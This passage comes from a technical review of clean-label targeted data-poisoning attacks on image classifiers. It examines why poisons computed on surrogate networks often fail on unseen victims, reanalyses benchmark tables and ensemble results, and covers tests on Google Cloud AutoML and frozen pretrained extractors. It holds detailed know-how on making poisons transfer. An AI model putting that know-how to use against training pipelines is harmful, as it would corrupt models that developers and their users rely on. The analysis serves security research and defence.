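| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | Already the baseline |
| Bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| The original paper's pair of classes | 80% | 83% |
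| Target mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |
| Victim of an architecture the attacker did not use | 4% | 16% |

Switching from Adam to SGD lowered Convex Polytope's success rate from 37% to 12% but raised feature collision's from 42% to 51%. These results are more mixed than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest when they write that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. They tested SGD only together with normalisation and augmentation, so its separate effect is unknown. The paper's text also gives Convex Polytope's rate after the switch as 19.09%, which matches neither figure in the appendix.

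According to the benchmark paper, the 8/255 bound significantly weakened every attack, but Convex Polytope's drop from 88% to 80% could be due to chance. Feature collision lost almost all its effectiveness, but its original version had no hard bound and used a 30% overlay of the target, which far exceeds 8/255.

According to the text, every attack except the clean-label backdoor, which its designers intended for from-scratch training, did better when the pretraining and fine-tuning data had different classes. The appendix seems to contradict this, because feature collision falls from 92% to 16%, but the likely explanation is that the test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18. Feature collision managed only 4% on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, so 16% is an improvement, and the hidden-trigger backdoor likewise rose from 18% to 25%. Convex Polytope provides the cleanest comparison because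 its baseline already used a ResNet-18, and its success rate rose from 88% to 100%. An extractor that has never learned to separate frogs from ships may make the linear layer easier to attack.

The original papers' choice of classes did not make the attacks look more effective. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise both papers for testing a fixed pair of classes, but in their own tests the fixed pairs gave slightly lower success rates than random pairs.

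The size of the training set had a much larger effect, even with the poisoned share fixed at 1%. As the set grew from 500 images to 50,000, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78% and Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. The two attacks were equally successful at 20,000 images. An experimenter's conclusion about which attack works better would therefore depend on the size of the training set.

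Those tests used each attack's own baseline set-up. Under the benchmark's conditions, Convex Polytope's white-box success rate was 19% with 5 poisons in 500 images, 33% with 25 in 2,500 and 4% with 500 in 50,000. The benchmark's chosen size, 2,500 images, gave the attack its highest rate.

### How much of the loss comes from not knowing the network?

A black-box attack can fail because the attacker lacks information about the victim or because the attack would have failed even with full information. Most of the changes in the table cause the second kind of failure. A tighter bound, a better training recipe or a different victim architecture reduces the success rate even when the attacker knows everything about the victim.

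Feature collision's black-box test is the clearest case. The attack's 4% success rate on ResNet-18 is no lower than its white-box rate on the same network, so the whole drop in success comes from changing the victim network, not from the attacker knowing less about it.

Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 88% on ResNet-18 to 16% on MobileNetV2. Schwarzschild and colleagues report no white-box attack on MobileNetV2 in this set-up, so the drop could have occurred because the attacker didn't know the model or because MobileNetV2 is harder to poison.

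The mirrored target belongs in neither group, because the attacker still knows the network perfectly and lacks only the exact picture it will classify. Schwarzschild and colleagues use mirroring as a stand-in for a new photograph of the same object, since nobody can rephotograph the objects in CIFAR-10. But the baseline networks had not trained on mirrored images, so their training did little to make the features of a picture and its mirror image similar. The attack might succeed more often against a victim trained with random flips.

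Like the Convex Polytope test, the main benchmark includes no white-box attack on any of the unseen networks. When Bullseye Polytope falls from 85.0% on ResNet-18 to 8.5% on VGG11 and MobileNetV2, some of the drop could therefore come from those two networks being harder to poison. The white-box column does show how far success can fall even when the attacker knows the network. Convex Polytope fell 55 percentage points, from 88% in its rebuilt original test to 33% in the benchmark's white-box test, then another 26 points to 7% on unseen networks.

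### What an ensemble changed

In an appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues report repeating the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning tests with larger budgets and with poisons computed on several networks at once. These tests provide the best evidence that the unseen networks can be poisoned at all.

| Attack | Poisons | One surrogate, white-box | One surrogate, black-box | Ensemble, white-box | Ensemble, black-box |
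|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| Feature collision | 100 | 59% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Feature collision | 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope | 50 | 24% | 8% | 22% | 22% |
| Convex Polytope | 100 | 38% | 2.5% | 33% | 28% |
| Convex Polytope | 250 | 49% | 5% | 47% | 37% |

With one surrogate, a larger budget helped mostly against the known network. As the number of poisons rose from 50 to 250, feature collision's success rate rose from 23% to 93% on that network, but only from 7% to 17% on the unseen networks. Adding poisons helps little if they all miss the target in the victim's feature space. With the ensemble, 250 poisons succeeded 69% of the time on supposedly unseen victims, and Convex Polytope's rate rose from 5% to 37%.

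Whether this counts as black-box success depends on which networks were in the ensemble. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't list them, saying only that the attacker uses several architectures. The only networks they list as pretrained on CIFAR-100 are ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, and any ensemble of two or more of these architectures must include at least one of the two victims'. They trained ten copies of each architecture, so the ensemble could have included a victim's architecture without its exact weights, which would make the test grey-box for that victim. If it also included the exact weights, the test was effectively white-box for that victim.

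The results suggest that the victims were not very unfamiliar. With one surrogate, feature collision did 16 to 76 points worse on the unseen networks than on the known one. With the ensemble, the gap was never more than 10 points, and with 50 poisons the attack worked slightly better on the "unseen" networks. This would happen if the ensemble were an equally good substitute for all three networks. It could also happen if poisons computed on a few varied networks worked well on most others, but that is the claim that needs testing.

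The 69% figure has two further weaknesses. First, the fine-tuning set contains 250 images of each class, so an attacker who alters 250 base-class images has altered the entire class, and the victim trains on no clean examples of it. The correctly labelled images of the target's own class still work against the attack, but a budget ten times the benchmark's usual one helps the attacker a great deal. Second, the reported error bar matches 100 evaluations, whereas those for most of the black-box results at smaller budgets match 200, the number expected from testing two victims in 100 trials each. The 69% may therefore come from only one of the two victims, possibly one whose architecture was in the ensemble.

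Even so, the comparison shows that these victims were not simply immune, a possibility the main table left open. If the ensemble included the victims' networks, the victims were vulnerable to an attacker who knew them, and the single-surrogate rate was only 17% mainly because the single-surrogate attacker did not. If the ensemble did not include them, black-box poisoning works much better than it appears to in the main table.

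The ensemble results also reverse the ranking that Zhu and colleagues found. Convex Polytope did much better than feature collision in their tests, but with 250 poisons in the benchmark it reached only 37%, against 69% for feature collision. Zhu and colleagues used five poisons and limited the visible change differently for each attack, with a penalty for feature collision and a hard bound for Convex Polytope. Schwarzschild and colleagues put both under the same bound. The number of poisons probably matters as well, since the two attacks were about level with 50. Feature collision pulls every poison towards the target, so 250 poisons can surround it with base-class labels. Convex Polytope meets its objective once a few poisons enclose the target, so the rest may contribute little.

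### Why 7% and about 50% are compatible

Zhu and colleagues reported success rates close to or above 50% for Convex Polytope on most of their frozen-feature victims, but its success rate in the benchmark was 7%. The two experiments have little in common beyond the attack and the share of poisoned images.

| Condition | Original frozen-feature test | Benchmark's black-box test on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
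| Surrogates | 18, from six architectures | One ResNet-18 |
| Victims | Six with a surrogate's architecture, two without | Two, both without |
| Perturbation bound | 25.5/255 | 8/255 |
| Pretraining data | CIFAR-10, the same classes as in fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, different classes |
| Pretraining augmentation | None | Random crops and flips |
| Poisons and fine-tuning images | 5 of 500 | 25 of 2,500 |
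| Target and base class | Frog and ship | Random |
| Success rate | Close to or above 50% on most victims | 7% on average |

The single-change tests give some idea of which differences matter. In the white-box baseline, the choice of classes lowered Convex Polytope's success rate by 5 points, and the tighter bound lowered it by 8. Aghakhani and colleagues found a similarly modest effect when they tightened the bound on their own attack by about as much. Different pretraining classes, if anything, made the victim easier to attack. The training recipe lowered success by up to 76 points, and using one surrogate instead of an ensemble lowered it by 14 to 32 points on the benchmark's unseen victims, depending on the budget. These losses can't be added together, because Schwarzschild and colleagues measured them in different set-ups, but the recipe and the number of surrogates are the most likely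 to matter.

The benchmark is therefore not a failed replication of the original result, because it never repeats the original attack. Its text is also wrong that the earlier work did not consider a black-box scenario, since Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that they set out to attack unknown, black-box classifiers. The printed formula for feature collision is wrong too, because it matches each poison's features to those of its own base image. The unaltered base image would satisfy that formula perfectly and do no harm. The 92% baseline shows that the experiments must have used the correct objective, with the target's features.

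### Two readings of the same evidence

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the impressive results in earlier papers were largely "artifacts of inconsistent experimental design" and that the attacks fail in realistic settings. The attack papers describe a more serious threat. Zhu and colleagues, for example, thought Convex Polytope might stay powerful even against a victim model trained on data the attacker had never seen.

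The benchmark supports the sceptical reading for an attacker with one surrogate and a limited budget. Published success rates depend heavily on details that a real victim would choose without the attacker in mind, and limiting visible changes strongly affects some attacks. But the benchmark imposes the one-surrogate rule, whereas a real attacker can download many networks for free. Convex Polytope computes its poisons on an ensemble because poisons computed on a single network overfit to it. The main table doesn't include an attacker with several surrogates, and the appendix that does include one doesn't establish how unfamiliar the victims were.

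In other respects, the benchmark makes the attack easier, because the attacker has the exact target picture and a surrogate trained in the same way as the victims. Without those advantages, the success rate might be below 7%, although it is already too low to fall much.

Schwarzschild and colleagues still write that some recent methods are cause for concern. Bullseye Polytope's white-box scores of 85% and 100% support that concern for victims who build on a public network that the attacker can identify.

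The leaderboard doesn't show whether later attacks do better on unseen networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues invite submissions and ask entrants to put their poisoned datasets online so that others can check the results. But in June 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the six attacks from the paper, the newest from 2020, and no ensemble scores. Researchers may have reported benchmark results elsewhere without submitting them, so the lack of new entries isn't evidence that the attacks have stopped improving.

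## What decides whether a poison works on a network the attacker has not seen?

When a black-box attack fails, the attacker may have been wrong about the network, the training data or the target, and a single success rate doesn't show which. Suciu and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a framework called FAIL. The letters stand for the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the instances (training examples) the attacker has, and leverage, meaning the features the attacker can alter. The researchers ran their own targeted clean-label attack, StingRay, while restricting one of the four at a time.

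StingRay starts from training examples that already carry the label the attacker wants and lie close to the target in feature space. It changes each one slightly to resemble the target more, and keeps adding poisons until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the budget runs out. On images it closely resembles feature collision, but it matches activations at the third hidden layer. Suciu and colleagues expected features from earlier layers to transfer better to other networks but to require larger changes to the image.

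The experiments included attacks on 100 images, using a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and on 1,717 apps, using Drebin, an Android malware detector with a linear classifier. In the table, an attack counts as a success only if it worked on the surrogate and then on the victim.

| What the attacker lacks | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 70% | 50% |
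| Most features (knows 39% of pixels, 20% of app features) | 63% | 3% |
| Some features (knows 66% of pixels, 60% of app features) | 71% | 12% |
| The exact algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training set | 68% | 27% |
| The victim's own training set, but has similar data | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Control over some features | 70–78% | 12–32% |

A caption in the paper gives 39% and 66% as the shares of pixels that are unknown. These must be the known shares, because cutting six or three pixels from every edge of a 32-by-32 picture leaves 39% or 66% of its pixels.

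Hiding features from the attacker reduced the attack's success against the malware detector the most. When the attacker knew 60% of the features, StingRay fooled the surrogate 77% of the time but the victim only 12% of the time, so the attacker would have greatly overestimated how well the attack was working. Limiting the attacker's training data also lowered the success rate, from 50% to 27% with a tenth of the victim's training examples and to 21% with the same number of different examples. Most of that drop came from having fewer examples rather than different ones.

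The last row mixes two restrictions, because Suciu and colleagues limited the attacker's training data as well as the features it could alter. With all the training data, an attacker who could alter only the features in an app's manifest file still succeeded 32% of the time. Limited leverage was a greater obstacle in a third application, which uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. Even a white-box attacker succeeded only 6% of the time there, because posting tweets doesn't change the databases.

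None of the restrictions lowered the attack's success rate on the image classifier by more than eight percentage points, and with 100 targets each rate has a standard error of about five points. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret adds little protection. But the surrogate networks were similar to the victim, with one fewer hidden layer or half as many neurons in the fully connected layers. The victim also started from a trained network and was updated on batches of 32 images containing 4, 16 or 32 poisons, whichever number worked best. The attacker always aimed for the surrogate's second choice of label, which is probably the easiest to reach. The experiment shows that small differences in architecture need not matter when conditions favor the attacker, which is compatible with the large drops between ResNet-18 and VGG11 in the benchmark.

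### Gradient alignment as an explanation

Demontis and colleagues offer a more general account of why attacks carry over. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel of a poison, and the victim then retrains. Let g be the gradient that lists how much the attacker's objective would improve on the victim for a small change to each pixel, and let ĝ be the same gradient for the surrogate. The attacker has only ĝ and moves the pixels in that direction. If the total change has length ε and the objective is close to linear, the improvement on the victim is about

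$$\varepsilon \, \|g\| \cdot \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\| \, \|g\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. A white-box attacker would follow g itself and gain ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box gain that the attacker still gets on the unknown model. For the extractors a + 10b and a + 10c in the earlier four-coordinate example, the cosine is 1/101.

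*Witches' Brew* uses "alignment" differently, to mean the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the poisons' gradient, both taken with respect to the weights of one network. Poisons can be almost perfectly aligned in this sense on the surrogate and still fail on the victim, because the pixel changes that align them on the surrogate may do nothing on another network.

The other factor, ‖g‖, measures how vulnerable the victim is to any attacker, including one who knows it completely. A low black-box success rate could result from a small ‖g‖ or a small cosine, and distinguishing them requires an attack computed on the victim's own architecture. The benchmark could not make this distinction for its unseen networks.

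Demontis and colleagues' third measure depends only on the surrogate. They retrain it on fresh samples of similar data and record how much its loss at a given point varies. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may be optimising against a loss peculiar to one training run. Models with little regularisation tend to have larger gradients and more variable losses. Demontis and colleagues call such models more complex, but warn against comparing complexity between different learning algorithms.

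They tested the account on poisoning attacks, using handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisons. The surrogates were support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes) and logistic and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularisation. Alignment correlated with the ratio of black-box to white-box damage. The best surrogates were mostly about as complex as the victim, whereas simpler surrogates worked better for evasion. Variability mattered less than alignment, and for support vector machines, poisons made with more variable surrogates even transferred better. On a second task, recognising faces with 300 training images, the surrogate's complexity made no significant difference to the average black-box result.

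Unlike targeted attacks, these experiments used poisons meant to raise the victim's overall error, and deep networks appeared only as victims. Computing g requires differentiating through all of training, which is feasible for a support vector machine but not for a ResNet. Poisons computed on simple linear surrogates also worked poorly on the neural networks, perhaps because a large network can fit a few odd examples without changing how it classifies the rest. The derivation doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, so it should also apply to a single target, at least for small changes. Some later results suggest that alignment doesn't explain most of the failures to transfer between deep networks.

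### Some targets are easier to poison than others

The target image affects the outcome, sometimes more than the network does. Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict, without running any attack, which test images are easy to poison. Their main predictor, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of checks during clean training in which the model labels an image correctly.

How consistently networks classify the target correctly during training matters more than how confident they are about it at the end. In a test with airplanes that the attacker wanted labelled as birds, the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on airplanes that networks had classified correctly almost throughout training, and 90.5% of the time on those that had taken longer to settle. Networks trained without poison ended up at least 99.8% confident, on average, about both groups, so a developer who inspected only the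 finished model would have seen no warning.

The same pattern appeared with frozen features, in a set-up close to the benchmark's. In this experiment, Xu and colleagues kept only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, so mistakes the models make without poisoning can't explain the difference.

| Attack on a frozen ResNet-18 | 50 targets with the highest accuracy during training | 50 targets with the lowest |
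|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

A larger poison budget didn't make up for a hard target. On ten hard images, gradient matching succeeded 63.8% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned and 72.5% with 5%. On ten easy images, it succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poisoned.

But these comparisons use extreme targets, and the predictor is much weaker on ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144, or about 2% of the variation, for gradient matching. A version that doesn't need the true label counts how often the networks agree on any one label. Its correlations were −0.390 for Bullseye Polytope and −0.095 for gradient matching. With 200 targets, a correlation of −0.095 could easily be chance, though Xu and colleagues call this version a reliable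 substitute.

Two further measures take the attacker's chosen label into account. Poisoning distance is the length of the shortest single step, taken from the clean weights along the gradient a mislabelled target would produce, that makes the network accept the wrong label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : \text{the network with weights } \theta - \eta \, g_t \text{ gives } x^t \text{ the label } y^{\text{adv}}\}$$

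For ships, the hardest label to induce had an average distance of 0.119 and a success rate of 67%, and the easiest had 0.085 and 93%. For horses, the easier label had the larger distance. The last measure is a theoretical lower bound on the share of poisons needed to make training settle at the altered weights. The averages Xu and colleagues report are all below 0.4%, under the 1% budget they used, so on average the bound doesn't rule out any of these attacks and only ranks them.

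None of this has yet been tested with a surrogate and victim of different architectures, the case most relevant to black-box attacks. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's architecture to measure the worst case. Ergodic prediction accuracy separated easy from hard targets on both VGG-13 and ResNet-18, but the surrogate matched the victim each time. An image that confuses one network during training may well confuse others, which would make it a good target for poisons computed on a different network. Testing this would require computing the predictor on one architecture and comparing it with attack success rates on another. Until that is done, a high black-box success rate measured on a few random targets might reflect easy targets more than poisons that transfer well.

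### When the attacker doesn't have the exact picture

An attack's success can depend heavily on having the exact picture of the target, as the benchmark's tests with mirrored targets showed. Aghakhani and colleagues tried a more realistic version of Bullseye Polytope, in which the attacker has several photographs of one car and places them all near the middle of the poisons. The victim networks gave the attacker's label to 49.56% of the views the attacker had not used.

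Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, studied the same problem for victim models trained from scratch. They used 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full rotation. Poisons computed by gradient matching from a single view worked mainly on views from similar angles.

They attribute part of this to the length of the poisons' gradient. Gradient matching aligns its direction with the target's and ignores its length. The poisons are correctly labelled images that the network already fits, so their gradients tend to be short. In the earlier two-weight example, a target gradient of (3, 4) and a poison gradient of (4, 3) had a cosine of 0.96. A poison gradient of (0.4, 0.3) has the same cosine, but a training step on it lowers the attacker's loss only a tenth as much, and the clean images can more easily cancel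 it. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the product

$$\|g_p - g_t\|^2 \cdot \left(1 - \frac{g_p \cdot g_t}{\|g_p\| \, \|g_t\|}\right)$$

where g_t is now the average gradient over all the photographs the attacker has. They prove that, for one small training step and equal cosines, the longer poison gradient also does better on any other view whose gradient is close enough to that average. The result says nothing about how many real views meet the condition, which only the experiments can show.

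The attacker had ten photographs of a car and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16/255. The attack succeeded on 83.2% of the remaining views, averaged over four architectures that the attacker knew, while gradient matching given the same photographs reached 63.7%. More than half of the gain came from one small network, where the rate rose from 30.38% to 76.48%. On ResNet-18 it rose only from 82.40% to 90.13%. Clean models gave the cars the attacker's label at most 1.11% of the time, so chance contributed very little.

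Ten photographs also cover a full rotation fairly well. If they were evenly spaced, every test view would be within about 18 degrees of one of them. Chen and colleagues extended the test to a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard, each photographed in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. With 100 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the held-out pictures. But the attacker had ten pictures from each scene, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work with a new background or new lighting.

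Digitally altered copies did not substitute for real photographs of the target. When Chen and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the attacker's target images, the attack succeeded less often, possibly because the poisons were then partly fitted to variations that the real car never showed. An attacker who has only one picture of the target therefore faces a harder problem than the white-box results suggest.

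### The choice of surrogate can matter more than the victim

Chen and colleagues also computed poisons on each of four architectures and tested them on all four. Their results show how well poisons work on each victim when made for its own architecture, a comparison the benchmark lacked. LeViT-384 is the only one of the four that uses attention layers of the kind found in transformers.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT-384 victim | Average over the three unseen victims |
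|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 40.78% | 17.18% | 10.10% | 22.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.68% | 81.87% | 30.60% | 15.70% | 35.7% |
| VGG11 | 80.17% | 74.42% | 84.44% | 61.09% | 71.9% |
| LeViT-384 | 32.89% | 14.03% | 57.32% | 81.97% | 34.7% |

The average success rate was about 85% when the surrogate and victim architectures matched and about 41% when they didn't. All four victims were easy to poison for an attacker who knew the architecture, so the low rates are due to the mismatch rather than to resistant victims. For example, VGG11 had the lowest rate of the benchmark's three from-scratch victims under gradient matching, at 8%, and ResNet-18 poisons also did badly on it here, but poisons crafted on VGG11 itself succeeded 84.44% of the time.

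Alignment alone also doesn't easily explain the results in the table. A cosine is the same in both directions, so two badly aligned architectures should be bad surrogates for each other. But poisons computed on VGG11 worked on ResNet-18 80.17% of the time, while those computed on ResNet-18 worked on VGG11 only 17.18% of the time. The symmetry is exact only when the limit is on the total length of the change. With a limit on each pixel, the measure can differ somewhat between the two directions, and success rates don't rise in proportion to the attacker's gain. Even so, a gap of 63 points suggests that some other property of the surrogate also matters, perhaps the variability that Demontis and colleagues describe. Nobody appears to have measured that variability for these networks.

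It is also unclear which architectures make good surrogates. Chen and colleagues point out that VGG11 has no residual connections, the shortcuts that let a ResNet's signal skip layers. Huang and colleagues found the reverse ranking with MetaPoison: ResNet20 was a better surrogate than VGG13. The two groups used different attacks, network sizes and targets, any of which could explain the difference in rankings.

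The VGG11 row gives the most favourable black-box figures, and Chen and colleagues used it for their main comparison because it had done best.

| Victim, with poisons computed on VGG11 | Gradient matching (direction only) | Direction and length |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.13% | 80.17% |
| MobileNetV2 | 41.46% | 74.42% |
| LeViT-384 | 51.34% | 61.09% |
| Average | 51.31% | 71.89% |

The new objective improves on the one in *Witches' Brew* here by about 20 percentage points. But an attacker who had picked ResNet-18, the usual choice in this literature, to craft the poisons would have averaged 22.7% even with the new objective. In a further test, the attack succeeded 41.03% of the time against a Swin V2 transformer. This result and the one for LeViT-384 are more direct evidence that poisons can work on attention-based networks than the studies on tracing datasets provide, though both come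 from small CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation bound of 16/255, which allows visible changes.

Attacks also succeeded less often when the attacker and victim differed in whether they augmented their training images. Chen and colleagues tested this using ResNet-18 for both parties and changing only the augmentation. The attack succeeded 90.13% of the time when both augmented and 79.42% when neither did. Success fell to 33.57% when only the attacker augmented, and to 62.88% when only the victim did. A wrong guess about augmentation could therefore reduce success more, even on a known architecture, than moving from VGG11 to ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2 did. Chen and colleagues didn't change architecture and augmentation together, although the LeViT-384 victims did train for longer and in larger batches than the rest.

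They also tested their objective on the common benchmark, where the target is a single known image and the attacker must use ResNet-18. It succeeded on 42% of MobileNetV2 victims and 20% of VGG11 victims, an average of 31%. They list gradient matching at 36% and 8%, although the benchmark paper lists 25% for MobileNetV2. Their objective does better by either figure, but the improvement is modest given that each rate is based on about 100 trials. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates with different random starts raised the MobileNetV2 rate to 57% but left the VGG11 rate almost unchanged at 19%.

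Minimising only the distance between the two gradients, the first factor in the product, worked well on the rotating cars but reached only 19% on the benchmark's ResNet-18, against 45% for the cosine alone. Geiping and colleagues had also found the cosine more effective for single images on ResNet-18. The best method for a varying object may not be the best for one fixed picture.

### Why a repeated pattern carries over more easily

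Some clean-label attacks work much better than targeted poisoning against unknown models, but they are backdoors. For example, Silent Killer (2023) and Checkerboard (2026) each use one fixed pattern and report success against victims whose architecture the attacker did not know.

A simple model shows why a fixed pattern has an advantage. Suppose the victim is a linear classifier that works directly on the pixels, and the attacker adds the same pattern t to n training images of the base class. A training step moves the weights towards those images. Afterwards, the base-class score of a new image z that carries the pattern has risen by an amount proportional to

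$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i + t) \cdot (z + t)$$

Every term of this sum, when expanded, contains t·t, which is always positive. The other parts depend on what the pictures show and can partly cancel, but the pattern's contribution adds up over all n terms. The attacker needs no surrogate model for this, because the training images and the test image contain the same pattern. Deep networks are more complicated, but they also learn features that recur with a label, whatever their architecture.

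An unmodified target shares no such pattern with its poisons. If each poison has its own small change Δ_i, the corresponding terms are Δ_i·x^t, which reliably help the attack only if the attacker chose the changes to suit the victim. Overlaying the target on the poisons, as Shafahi and colleagues did in their fifty-poison attack, would supply a shared pattern, but it would be easier to see.

A trigger is not enough to make a poison work on an unseen network. With clean labels, the poisoned images also contain an ordinary ship or frog, so the network can fit the label without using the trigger. Both clean-label backdoors in the common benchmark had black-box success rates about as low as those of the attacks without triggers. One of the two hides its trigger by matching features on a surrogate, so it has much the same difficulty as feature collision.

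Even a backdoor that works on every architecture would be weak evidence about targeted poisoning without a trigger. The backdoor attacker also controls the test input, and the attack's success rate usually covers many triggered images instead of one chosen photograph. Some trigger patterns also fool networks that never trained on poisoned data. In that case, part of the measured success is evasion, and researchers have to subtract the error rate of clean models on triggered images before attributing the rest to the poisons.

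## What is known about commercial services, large pretrained models and defended pipelines?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers built the victim model themselves, so they knew its architecture even when the attacker they were simulating did not. Google's Cloud AutoML was a stricter test because it hid the architecture and the training recipe. The service trained an image classifier on any dataset a customer uploaded, and customers could choose only the training time and a grade that set how fast the finished model would run. Huang et al. and Geiping et al. both attacked it in 2020.

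### Two small tests on Google Cloud AutoML

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with pictures of dogs that they had altered earlier using MetaPoison. Their targets were the first ten birds in the test set, and the service trained two models for each bird. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to alter ImageNet's pictures of Labrador retrievers, then had the service train five models. Their only target was a photograph of an otter.

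| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | ImageNet, just under 950,000 images |
| Surrogate architecture | ResNet20 | ResNet-18 |
| Poisons | 0.5% of the images, or 250 | 0.1% of the images, or about 950 |
| Share of the base class | 5% | Nearly all |
| Perturbation bound | 8/255 plus a small colour shift | 32/255 |
| Targets | 10 | 1 |
| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
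| Models that gave the target the attacker's label | More than 15% | 1 of 5 |
| Unpoisoned control | A screenshot of one prediction | None reported |

The ImageNet attack was allowed many poisoned images and large perturbations. AutoML accepted at most a million images, so Geiping and colleagues uploaded no more than 950 per class, and a poison budget of 0.1% covered almost every Labrador image. They also note that the attack needed larger perturbations on AutoML than in their grey-box tests. With half that budget and a quarter of that perturbation bound, the same attack had worked on 80% of newly trained ResNet-18 victims.

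There were too few trials to estimate a success rate. More than 15% of 20 models means at least four, and four successes in 20 independent trials give a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%. One success in five gives an interval of about 0.5% to 72%, and that applies only to the otter.

The poisons probably caused some of the successes, but without a proper control it's also unclear how many. Suppose an unpoisoned AutoML model classified 80% of CIFAR-10 correctly and spread its mistakes evenly, so that it called about 2% of birds dogs. The chance of four or more successes in 20 independent trials would then be about 0.1%. But the trials came in pairs, with two models for each bird. If the two models always agreed, two birds out of ten that they called dogs even without poisoning would be enough, and the chance would rise to about 2%. Birds may also look more like dogs than like trucks, which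 would raise it further.

The otter result is harder to interpret. "Labrador retriever" was among the five most likely labels, out of 1,000, for all five models, and Geiping and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack had a measurable effect. A label chosen at random would be in the top five only 0.5% of the time, but otters are brown and furry, as some Labradors are, so an unpoisoned AutoML model might have ranked the label that high too.

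Both teams still had the exact target image and surrogates trained on the same datasets they uploaded, advantages that a real attacker might lack. The tests therefore show that poisons can occasionally work when the architecture and training recipe are unknown, but neither team tested them on unfamiliar training data. Google also didn't disclose whether its models started from random weights or from a pretrained network, which could make a large difference to an attacker.

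### When the victim uses a public pretrained network

A developer who builds on a public network may not be a true black-box victim, even if they keep their choice of network private. Goldblum and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute poisons on many public networks at once, and one of them may be the one the developer used.

Let q be the probability that the attacker's collection includes the victim's extractor. If the attack succeeds at rate w on extractors in the collection and at rate b on all others, its overall success rate is

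$$r = q\,w + (1-q)\,b$$

In the common benchmark, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the known CIFAR-10 extractor and 8.5% of the time on unseen ones. At those rates, an attacker whose collection of extractors included the victim's half the time would succeed in about 47% of attacks. A study could report that as a black-box rate, even though the attack rarely worked on extractors outside the collection. The success rate on included extractors would probably be lower than 85% in practice, since the poisons would have to work on several networks at once.

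Including the victim's architecture among the surrogates can help even when no surrogate has the victim's exact weights. Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on the benchmark's from-scratch victims, which start from new random weights. Poisons computed on four ResNet-18 surrogates succeeded on 7% of VGG11 victims. With six surrogates, two from each of the three victim architectures, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35%. These surrogates covered every victim architecture in the test, although Geiping and colleagues describe the poisons as generalising across architectures.

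Knowing the starting weights can help an attacker even if the victim then updates every layer. Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison against a victim that fine-tuned a network end to end on CIFAR-10, starting from pretrained weights they knew. They reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Against victims trained from scratch, 500 poisons succeeded only 40–90% of the time. The fine-tuning result is white-box, but it would apply equally if the victim fine-tuned privately and the attacker correctly guessed the pretrained network.

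### What a known extractor allows an attacker to do

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, studied victims who use a large public network as a frozen feature extractor and train only a linear layer on top of it. The extractors included a vision transformer and the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. The attacker knew the extractor's weights, the victim's training data and the training procedure.

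The goal was to lower the victim's accuracy on all test images. This is much harder than changing the label of one image, so the results can't be read as success rates for targeted attacks. They do show how much requiring plausible images limits an attacker who knows the extractor perfectly.

In their strongest attack, feature matching, the attacker first chooses weights for the linear layer that classify badly, then finds feature vectors that would push training towards those weights. Finally, the attacker uses a method adapted from feature collision to search for images that have nearly those features but still resemble ordinary training images.

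Only the last step, making images that produce the harmful feature vectors, is difficult. When Lu and colleagues inserted the vectors directly, equal in number to 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. A real attacker couldn't do this, because the victim computes the features from images. When they used poisoned images instead, accuracy fell by 21.5 points, but 12% of the images had pixel values outside the normal range. After they removed those images, accuracy fell by only 7.2 points.

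The table compares feature matching with an older attack that optimises the images directly. The feature-matching figures exclude the abnormal images.

| Frozen extractor | New task | Clean accuracy | Loss from direct optimisation | Loss from feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 4.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 4.3 points | 6.3 points |
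| ResNet-50 from CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 4.4 points | 7.1 points |
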